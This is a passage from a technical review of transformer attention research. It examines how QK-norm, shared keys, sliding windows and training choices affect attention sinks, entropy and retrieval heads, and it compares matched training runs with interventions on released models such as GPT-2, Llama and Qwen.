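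The retrieval-head scores were meant to avoid this problem. Bertsch and colleagues measured how strongly each head attended to the needle while the model wrote its answer, using only the documents where the model answered correctly. The scores were very low in every model and barely differed between designs. The models may be too weak for the method to identify retrieval heads, or something else may determine long-text ability this early in training.

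So the best-known candidate mechanism for retrieval gave no usable result. This is not evidence that all the designs have the same retrieval heads.

### Does QK-norm raise or lower entropy?

The paper is inconsistent about whether QK-norm raises or lowers entropy. In a heading, Bertsch and colleagues state that high entropy and attention sinks are both good signs and that QK-norm reduces both. Directly below, they cite Yang and colleagues for the opposite finding, that models with QK-norm have higher entropy. In the next sentence of the April 2026 version, Bertsch and colleagues add that they observed this effect too. The August version omits that sentence.

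A figure in the OlmPool paper plots each model's entropy at 32K against its sink strength. Entropy in the full-attention layers ranges from roughly 5 to 8, and sink strength from near zero to about 20%. According to the caption, the models cluster by whether they have QK-norm. Together, the figure and heading place the QK-norm models at lower entropy and weaker sinks. But the August version states the direction for entropy only in the heading, and Ai2's announcement mentions only the sinks. The sink result is safe to rely on, but the entropy result needs checking against the released models.

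The direction of the entropy change matters because losing a sink would normally raise entropy. Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on one sink token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, giving an entropy of 6.0 nats. If the sink disappears and the head spreads all its attention evenly over the same 1,000 tokens, entropy rises to 6.9 nats. To get below 6.0 with an even spread, the head would have to concentrate on fewer than about 415 of those tokens.

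If the heading is right, QK-norm makes heads lose their attention sinks and attend to a narrower set of ordinary tokens, rather than simply flattening attention. Those may well be nearby tokens. Bertsch and colleagues also measured attention to the preceding 100 tokens, but they don't report how it varies with QK-norm.

Such a result could be compatible with Yang and colleagues' higher entropy, because they combined the heads' attention before calculating entropy, whereas Bertsch and colleagues measured each head separately. If 1,024 heads each put all their attention on a different token, every head has an entropy of zero, but their combined attention has an entropy of 6.9 nats. QK-norm could make individual heads sharper while making them differ more in which tokens they attend to.

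The models also differ. Yang and colleagues used headwise QK-norm, while most of the QK-norm models in OlmPool use the layerwise version. Calculating entropy both ways on the same OlmPool models would show whether the results really conflict.

### Mechanism tests that the checkpoints allow

OlmPool shows that attention patterns differ between designs, most clearly in the strength of sinks and the attention to a hidden fact. The models also behave differently on long texts, but how this relates to the differences in attention is still an open question. A model that retrieves badly might have the same retrieval heads as a better one but with weaker attention, or it might have fewer retrieval heads or rely on a different circuit. It could also find the fact and then fail to use it.

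Bertsch and colleagues released 988 checkpoints, 38 for each model, covering both pretraining and context extension. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have used them to trace circuits. The training configurations are public, but in May the code repository, Ai2's *OlmPool*, didn't yet include the promised analysis scripts.

The pair that scores 53.7 and 46.3 is the most useful for studying QK-norm because both models use prenorm, windows and 32 key-value heads, and they share starting weights. Shuffling key lengths between texts in both models, as Tao and colleagues did in much smaller ones, could show whether the better model depends on a signal that QK-norm removes. Multiplying the QK-norm model's logits by a constant and repeating the long-text tests could show whether flatter attention explains the gap.

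The two models pretrained on 4K texts, one with windows and one without, should be nearly identical until the context extension begins. Any circuit that differs between them afterwards must have changed within 10 billion tokens, and checkpoints from the extension could show when.

Ai2 warns that these models are very poor at most tasks, and a knockout reveals little about a task that a model mostly fails. The repeated-sequence test for induction heads is a more realistic starting point, since much smaller models pass it. Running it on successive checkpoints would show whether QK-norm, windows or shared keys affect when induction heads form. Knocking out those heads would then show whether the long-text scores depend on them.

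## Shared keys and short windows: does the work move to other heads?

In OlmPool, long-text scores fell most in models that combined shared keys with windows. Both features keep every query head, but sharing makes several heads use the same keys and values, and windows stop the heads in most layers from attending to distant tokens.

If a head can no longer perform a function, such as retrieving a fact, the function may relocate to other heads that do the same computation. The model may instead lose the function, or a different computation may replace it. For example, several windowed layers may pass the fact forward in short hops. Telling these cases apart requires interventions. Relocation is only meaningful between kinds of heads or layers, because a head's exact position varies between seeds anyway.

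### Four query heads on one key

Suppose four query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. For head $h$, the logit and the contribution to the stream are

$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^{(h)} x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o^{(h)}_i = W_O^{(h)} \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Each of the four heads has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so they can attend to different tokens and write different outputs to the residual stream. But they all use the same key and value vectors at position $j$. With heads 128 entries wide, four separate key matrices could pick up up to 512 independent directions of the residual stream, while a shared one picks up at most 128. The same limit applies to values.

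Any one of the four heads can still do whatever it could do with its own key, but the heads can conflict with each other. With RoPE, a previous-token head typically uses fast-rotating pairs of key entries, where the key is nearly the same for every token, while a content-matching head uses slow pairs, where the key depends on the token. These two heads can share one key, because each head's query can ignore the pairs the other uses.

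Under headwise QK-norm, two heads that use separate parts of a shared key also divide its length. If each part gets half of the squared length and all gains are one, the highest possible logit for either head falls as much as if the head were half as wide. Larger gains can offset this.

Sharing also links the training of the heads in a group. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models through their attention weights, points out that one update to a shared key matrix shifts the patterns of every head in the group, each through its own query matrix. An update that helps the content-matching head can therefore disturb the previous-token head. A model could avoid this by learning the two in different groups, but it seems nobody has measured whether this happens.

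### Averaging the keys of a trained model

Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 so that heads with separate keys had to share them, which makes the converted model a natural place to look for work moving to other heads. They averaged the key matrices within each group, did the same for the values, and continued training for 5% of the original pretraining steps.

Averaging keys across heads should weaken a head that focuses sharply on one token. If four heads share the average of their old keys, a head's new logit is the average of its query's scores against those four keys. Suppose the head's old logit for the right token was 12 and all other scores were zero. The new logit is then 3, and with 2,048 keys, the weight on that token drops from 99% to 1%.

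Yet Ainslie and colleagues found that the grouped model worked reasonably well before any further training, while a version with a single key-value head per layer did not. One possible reason is that they converted only the decoder, the half of T5 that writes the output. The encoder, which reads the input, kept all its separate keys. The extra training took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 processors. Afterward, the grouped model almost matched the original, while the single-key version scored 0.6 points lower. Increasing the extra training from 5% to 10% helped little.

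They didn't examine any heads before or after, so the recovery could mean that each head regained useful keys, that other heads took over, or that the tasks never needed the heads that averaging damaged.

*Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) measures how similar every pair of heads is, regroups the heads so that similar ones share keys and values, and then rotates the heads within each group to align them. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its logits unchanged, so two heads can do the same thing in different coordinates, and averaging them without aligning them first would distort both. However, similar keys or values don't show what a head does.

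Training from scratch would be a better test, but the matched comparisons measure loss rather than what the heads do. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) found that adding query heads lowered loss more than adding the same number of key-value heads. That would make sense if heads can specialise while sharing keys, though loss alone can't confirm that they do. *Bifurcated Attention* (2024) estimates that a model with one key-value head per layer has to be about 10% larger to match one with separate keys. No published study seems to have trained matched models with separate keys, shared keys and latent attention and then compared what their heads do.

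### Counting retrieval heads

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) counts the heads that need distant text in released models, though not in a controlled comparison. The method saves memory by keeping the full cache only for those heads. To find them, it gives each key-value head a trainable gate that blends full attention with attention to only the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. It trains only the gates, using a task of recalling passkeys hidden in long texts and a penalty that pushes the gates towards zero.

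A Llama 2 model with separate keys needed full attention in 25% of its heads to match its original accuracy on a retrieval test, while a Llama 3 model with GQA needed it in 50%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models with GQA have a higher proportion of retrieval heads.

The two percentages count different things, because with GQA one gate covers a whole group of query heads. As *PeekKV* (2026) explains, a model can discard a stored key only when every query head in the group can do without it. With four query heads per group, half the groups would need full attention if as few as 12.5% of the query heads needed it (one in each of those groups) or as many as 50% (all four). If the heads that needed it were scattered at random, about 16% would be enough. So the Llama 3 model may well have a smaller share of retrieval heads than the Llama 2 model. The models also differ in their training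 data and much else.

Counts of individual query heads show no such gap. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored each head by how often the token it attended to most was the token the model was copying from the hidden fact at that step. About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 in every model family, including Mistral, which has GQA, and Llama 2 7B, which doesn't. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered retrieval scores to below 50 in every model they tested, while masking random heads lowered them much less. This comparison is also uncontrolled, but it gives no reason to think that sharing keys increases the number of retrieval heads.

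### How far stacked windows reach

A window limits how far back a token can read in one layer, but information can travel further over several layers because a token can read from a neighbour that has itself read from further back. *LT2* (2026) proves that information can travel at most $T(w-1)$ tokens through $T$ layers with a window of $w$ tokens. This table applies the formula to a 32-layer model with three windowed layers for every full-attention layer.

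| Window | Reach of three windowed layers | Reach of all 24 windowed layers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 381 | 3,048 |
| 1,024 | 3,069 | 24,552 |
| 4,096 | 12,285 | 98,280 |

With Olmo 3's window of 4,096 tokens, a fact at position 10,000 can spread as far as position 22,285 before the next full-attention layer. A head in that layer can then read the fact from any position in between, so it may put no weight on the tokens that state it.

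The windowed layers alone are unlikely to carry a fact across a 65,536-token text, although they could in principle. If three layers each spread their attention evenly over 4,096 tokens, the farthest token they reach contributes one part in 69 billion. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is on the order of one window at any depth, because of this dilution and because residual connections favour each token's own content. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes the effective reach as growing with depth, but much more slowly than the formula suggests.

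A head that attends sharply to one token could pass on that token's information almost intact, so dilution isn't a strict limit. The harder problem is that the tokens in between have to carry the fact before the question appears. In a document with hundreds of facts, the model has no way to select the one that will be needed.

### Ablations of window size and layer ratio

Gemma 2 alternates between layers with 4,096-token windows and layers with full attention. Gemma 3 shortens the windows to 1,024 tokens and uses five windowed layers for each full-attention layer. In ablations of both changes, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found that using even seven windowed layers per full-attention layer barely affected perplexity, and that making the windows much shorter also had little effect.

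In small 12-layer models, *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024) measured a loss of 2.786 when every layer used a 32-token window, and 2.705 when every fourth layer used full attention instead. Widening the windows in the other layers raised the loss slightly, to 2.715 at 128 tokens, then lowered it to 2.686 at 480. All of these losses were higher than the loss with full attention in every layer.

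Loss and perplexity are poor indicators of retrieval, as OlmPool showed. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked beyond them in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained matched models at several sizes, up to about half a billion non-embedding parameters, on 16,000-token texts. One design used full attention in every layer, while others alternated full-attention layers with layers limited to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary.

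The designs had almost the same validation loss. On tokens that need distant text, the 2,048-token model was clearly worse early in training, but fitted curves predict that the gap would nearly close with enough training. With 128-token windows, using three windowed layers per full-attention layer instead of one also hurt long-text prediction in the smallest models, but the difference closed as the models grew.

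### Where retrieval happens in windowed models

Qiao and colleagues then took trained 18-layer models and limited each full-attention layer to about the last 2,048 tokens. Every mixed design became much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text. Nine full-attention layers limited this way can still carry information across 18,432 tokens in hops, a distance longer than the texts. The models therefore evidently retrieved distant information by attending to it directly, not through a series of short hops.

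Qiao and colleagues also limited the other layers to about 2,048 tokens and saw little change. This control is informative only for the recurrent designs, because the windowed models already used windows of that length or shorter.

In a second experiment, one of eight numbers was hidden in a long text. At each layer, a simple classifier predicted the number from the vector at the last token. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

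| Layer | Full attention throughout | 128-token windows | 2,048-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (full) | 14.5% | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| 8 (windowed in the mixed models) | 16.5% | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| 9 (full) | 47.7% | 76.6% | 69.0% |
| 10 (windowed in the mixed models) | 95.3% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| 11 (full) | 92.8% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| 12 (windowed in the mixed models) | 92.3% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| 13 (full) | 89.6% | 85.0% | 61.4% |

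In the model with full attention throughout, a classifier's accuracy at reading the number from the model's activations rises almost entirely in layers 9 and 10. With 128-token windows in some layers, layer 10 can't attend directly to a distant number, and accuracy rises in steps at layers 7, 9, 11 and 13. The work seems to have moved to the remaining full-attention layers. But the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and no one ablated the heads that supplied it.

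Window size affected when retrieval heads formed. In runs of 4,000 steps with 2,048-token windows, the query weights of the strongest retrieval head received little training signal until about step 1,500. With shorter windows, the signal came much earlier. Other heads in the same model were not delayed. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". Their explanation is that a wide window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, which leaves little error for a retrieval head to reduce. They looked for retrieval heads only in full-attention layers, so their search couldn't have found any in windowed layers.

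Where retrieval heads form can also depend on depth. In two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found retrieval heads almost exclusively in the later half of the layers. In a smaller Qwen3 model, *HydraHead* (2026) found them scattered among ordinary heads, and disabling about 1% of all heads made retrieval collapse. None of these models has windowed layers, so windowing cannot explain where their retrieval heads are. To show that heads gather in full-attention layers, a study has to compare neighbouring layers at similar depths, as the table does.

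Retrieval also depends on the windowed layers. In Liu and colleagues' hybrids, adding noise to heads with a 128-token window hurt retrieval more than adding it to the NoPE heads that could see the fact. One reason may be that windowed layers write a signal about recency into the residual stream and NoPE layers use it, as *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) suggests. So reading the fact may have moved to other heads while other steps of the circuit stayed in the windowed heads.

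The best window size can also change during training. Liu and colleagues found that short windows worked better in pretraining on 4,000-token texts. When they trained the models further on 32,000-token texts, widening the windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens gave the best results. When the windows stayed at 128, the query and key weights changed far more in the windowed layers than in the full-attention layers, even though only the full-attention layers could read the newly available distant text.

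### A causal test with recurrent layers

The clearest evidence that one kind of layer can keep another from learning retrieval comes from models without windows. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with two recurrent and two attention layers to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 tokens. To measure how much a layer contributed to the copying, they replaced its output at the last position with its output for a text with a different digit, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right digit fell.

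In an unfrozen run, the recurrent layers did most of the retrieval. When Shen and colleagues froze those layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers' contribution immediately rose sharply, and their gradients grew to about ten times their size in an unfrozen run. After the recurrent layers were unfrozen, the attention layers' contribution kept growing if the freeze had begun before about step 125, but shrank again if it had begun later.

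This supports the explanation for Large-Window Laziness that whichever layers learn the task first remove the error that would have trained the others. But the models had only 3.6 million parameters, and a recurrent layer can carry a digit across any gap, unlike a windowed layer. Freezing the windowed layers in one of Qiao and colleagues' models would test the explanation directly.

In models that combine attention with recurrent layers, retrieval can instead depend mainly on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in released models of this kind, and retrieval fell to 0%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found that 11 of 20 attention heads were crucial for retrieval in its model, compared with 5 of 492 recurrent heads. The method had kept those 20 attention heads because they were important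 for retrieval in the original model, so the difference is partly a result of the design.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for induction heads. A windowed layer can hold a complete induction circuit as long as the token's earlier occurrence is inside the window, so there is less reason to expect these heads to move. Running the repeated-sequence test with gaps shorter and longer than the window, and knocking out heads in each kind of layer, would show whether a model learns one set of induction heads or two.

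## What released models show, and where the controls correct them

Developers train released models for much longer than researchers can train a matched set, so the circuits in released models are often better developed. Some researchers compare released models with each other, but these models differ in many ways. Others change one part of a single model and run it again. This controlled experiment shows what the finished model relies on, but not what another design would have learned.

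Attention sinks are a good case for comparing this evidence with matched runs, because researchers have studied them in both ways.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds learned biases to its queries and keys, so $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Their dot product is

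$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + q_i \cdot b_K$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends on the key's token but not the query's, so it shifts a token's logit by the same amount for every later token. In most heads of the deeper layers, the middle term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

This starts with the learned vector that GPT-2 adds at each position. The first feed-forward layer (MLP) turns the first position's vector into one with three extremely large entries out of 768, an example of massive activations. $W_K$ then maps those entries to a key that points in much the same direction as the query bias.

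Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel tested the circuit by running the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, maths problems and code. The table shows the share of attention that went to the first token from the second half of each text. If attention were spread evenly, the share would be 3.4%.

| Change to the model | Attention on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
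| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw signals of positions 1 and 2 | 55.7% |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip every feed-forward layer | 28.3% |
| Zero the three matching columns of $W_K$ | 36.7% |
| Zero three random columns of $W_K$ | 56.3% |

The sink depends on the first position, not on which word is there. Swapping the raw position signals made almost no difference, so the sink depends on the position signal after the feed-forward layer has processed it.

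The evidence for the other parts is less complete. Without the query bias, the first token still gets about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that something else must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward layer disrupts much more than the sink, so that test gives little evidence about the first layer in particular.

### Sinks in models that lack these parts

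Each part of this circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Llama models have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues' NoPE model has no position vectors. Sun and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers with attention layers in one of their matched 7-billion-parameter runs, and the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 73.9%.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce attention sinks through different circuits. They warn that changing the architecture may not prevent sinks, because models can learn to form them using the remaining components. Matched runs support this warning for changes that remove only one way of forming a sink, but not for adding a gate that can switch off each head, because the gate removes the need for a sink.

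The circuits may also be more alike than their parts are. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that part of $W_Q$ could replace a missing query bias. In the released Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, the first token's nearly constant vector produces keys that vary in only one or two dimensions, and the queries of sink heads lie close to them. In both GPT-2 and these models, then, a nearly constant key matches something that most queries share, but different parameters produce the match.

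(Not every model has massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work in which they did not form in models with explicit learned biases.)

### Moving the first token's key

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia models use RoPE, so they have no learned vector for the first position. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models' attention sinks depend on the first token's rotation. They rotated that token's key as though the token were at a random later position, up to the 64th, and left everything else unchanged.

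This test omits the special start marker that some models put before every text. The last column shows results when the 16th token can attend only to itself in every layer. All figures are sink rates at the usual 30% threshold.

| Model | First token, with marker | First token, no marker | First token, key moved | 16th token, reading only itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 84.0% |
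| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.3% | 3.4% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | not used | 81.7% | 79.3% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | not used | 73.4% | 75.5% | 47.0% |

Moving the key barely reduced the sink in any model, and in Mistral the sink grew. This rules out the first token's exact rotation as the main cause, but not every effect of RoPE, as Kiya and colleagues acknowledge. They moved only the key, and by at most 63 positions. A slow pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token would turn by only 0.006 radians over that distance, so a sink that relied on slow pairs would hardly change.

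Gu and colleagues' matched runs answer the broader question, since sinks also formed in their models without RoPE.

The last column suggests that the first token is instead distinctive because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its attention output contains no other token's value. Restricting the 16th token in the same way raised its sink rate from under 4% in every model to between 15% and 84%. Sun and colleagues describe a compatible mechanism in Llama 2. Attention applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, which pushes its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer greatly amplifies. When they tried every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven models, at least 98% developed massive activations.

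In GPT-2, by contrast, attending only to itself isn't enough to make the first token a sink. The sink disappears when the first token receives the second position's vector, even though the token still attends only to itself.

The causes of sinks also differ among the RoPE models. Mistral and Llama 3.2 have almost the same sink rate with the start marker, but without it Mistral loses nearly all of its sinks, while Llama 3.2 keeps most of its own. Mistral's sinks therefore depend mainly on the marker, which a comparison on ordinary prompts would not have shown.

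### A comparison that points the wrong way

In two models from *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, the first token gets very different shares of attention. It gets 25.0% in the model built on Olmo 3, which has layerwise QK-norm, and 3.0% in the one built on Qwen2.5, which has no QK-norm. From this comparison, layerwise QK-norm seems to make the attention sink about eight times as strong.

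No matched experiment supports that. Bertsch and colleagues found that sinks were weaker with QK-norm in OlmPool, and in Yang and colleagues' runs they almost disappeared with the headwise version. Tao and colleagues found almost no difference with the layerwise version. In another matched run, Sun and colleagues started from their design with extra output normalisation and replaced its input normalisation with QK-norm, and the sink rate fell from 44.7% to 42.0%.

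The other models in the vision-language study show how fragile the original comparison is. Developers had fine-tuned all six on images as well as text, and the study measured attention in their language parts. The last column, for the study's text-only reference model, gives the median weight that a late-layer head puts on its most-attended token, converted from the study's log-odds.

| Fine-tuned model | Text-only reference | QK-norm | First token's share after fine-tuning | Median top weight in reference |
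|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | headwise | 74% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | headwise | 70% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | none | 50% | 81% |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo 3 7B | layerwise | 25% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 3% | 76% |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.005% | 76% |

A comparison with LLaVA-OneVision instead of Qwen2.5-VL would have made QK-norm seem to halve the sink. The sink ranges from 0.005% to 50% across the three models without QK-norm, and the Olmo-based model falls inside that range.

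The sinks in the table reflect fine-tuning as well as the original design. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have the same text-only reference, yet their first-token shares differ by a factor of 600. In the same study, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with matched settings changed the median top weight from 60% to 55% with image data and to 64% with text alone.

Qwen2.5 adds learned biases to its queries, keys and values, but Olmo 3 doesn't. In GPT-2, removing the query bias more than halved attention to the first token, so this difference could matter a lot. The two models also differ in attention windows, shared keys and the placement of normalisation. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* notes that Olmo 3's training also included YaRN, which Qwen2.5 lacks.

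Comparing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 would keep the developer the same but wouldn't isolate QK-norm, because Qwen3 dropped the biases when it added QK-norm.

**Data and training settings.** Sun and colleagues' matched runs show how far ordinary training choices can move the sink rate.

| Change to the standard run | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6% | 11.8 |
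| Twice the learning rate | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Ungated feed-forward layers | 69.3% | 10.1 |

Each of these changes moved the sink rate by more than the 2.7 points in the QK-norm comparison. Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 differ in both training data and settings, and those differences alone could hide or reverse an effect of that size.

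The vision-language study measured attention only to the first token, from the last eight tokens of short prompts, in late layers. Bertsch and colleagues measured attention to the first 100 visible tokens in documents thousands of tokens long. Measuring only the first token misses any sink that moves to a different token, which may have happened in InternVL3. An even spread over a 100-token prompt would give the first token 1% of the attention, so 0.005% means that heads attend to it far less than to the average token.

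Some designs need a measure of their own. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different one for gpt-oss, which has learned sink logits.

### An average sink can hide weak heads

Before fine-tuning on images, the order reverses, with a median top weight of 56% in Olmo 3 and 76% in Qwen2.5. The top weight is for whichever token a head attends to most, so it doesn't strictly measure the first-token sink. But it does show that the 25.0% average doesn't describe a typical head well.

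Ten heads can average 25% of their attention on the first token if each puts 25% there, or if three put 80% there and seven put about 1%. Layerwise QK-norm makes an uneven split more likely, because a head with a small share of the layer's total query and key length also gets smaller logits. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* proposes that this is why Olmo 3 has few strong sinks despite substantial average attention to the first token.

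The per-head measure, median top weight, also predicted how much performance the models lost in fine-tuning better than average attention to the first token did. On a test of following explicit formatting instructions, Molmo2-O scored 18.7 points below its text-only reference, while the other five models scored 1.8 to 9.6 points below theirs. Across the six models, the median top weight had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the size of these drops. Judging by average attention to the first token, InternVL3 would have had the largest drop, but it lost only 8.9 points.

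This doesn't show that layerwise QK-norm weakens individual heads. In the study's larger comparison of 17 models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has no QK-norm, has a median top weight of 45%, lower than Olmo 3's. In Gu and colleagues' data, 99% of heads in the closely related Llama 3 8B count as having a sink, because the threshold they use is only 30%. So which model appears to have stronger sinks can depend on the measure.

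To test QK-norm directly, the study also added headwise QK-norm to a finished 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then fine-tuned that model and an unmodified copy on images. The modified model did worse throughout. At its first checkpoint it scored 11 on the instruction test, compared with 59.9 for the original model. But adding QK-norm suddenly changes the logits of heads trained without it, so the test can't show what QK-norm does when a model is trained with it from the start.

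### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

A single released model can disprove a general claim. Headwise QK-norm, for example, does not always eliminate sinks, although Yang and colleagues' matched runs might suggest that it does. Qwen3-8B has headwise QK-norm and very concentrated heads, and the two models fine-tuned from the Qwen3 family give the first token at least 70% of their attention.

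The two results may be compatible, because the prompts differed greatly in length. If the first token's logit exceeds all the others by 7, it gets 92% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 12% among 8,000. Qwen3's longer training could also have strengthened its sinks. Measuring Yang and colleagues' models on short prompts would help separate these explanations.

Interventions on a released model support causal claims about that model. They show that GPT-2's attention sink requires the first position's vector and that Mistral's depends mainly on the start marker. They can't show which design choice made the two models differ, or that a model trained without a part would lack the behaviour that part supports. Li's models, for example, learned induction even when a penalty blocked the usual RoPE solution.

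Matched runs can show what a design choice causes, but only at the sizes, training lengths and settings that researchers tried. Most of the matched sink studies examine only the attention pattern. For example, Gu and colleagues' models have sinks with both RoPE and learned positions, but nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-2 interventions on them. Repeating those interventions would show whether position encoding alone can change how a model forms its sink.

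The evidence is strongest where released models and matched training runs agree. Moving the first token's key barely weakens the sink in released RoPE models, and models trained without RoPE also form sinks. Learned sink logits drew attention away from the first token in Wang's small matched models, and gpt-oss-20b's attention weights suggest the same effect there.
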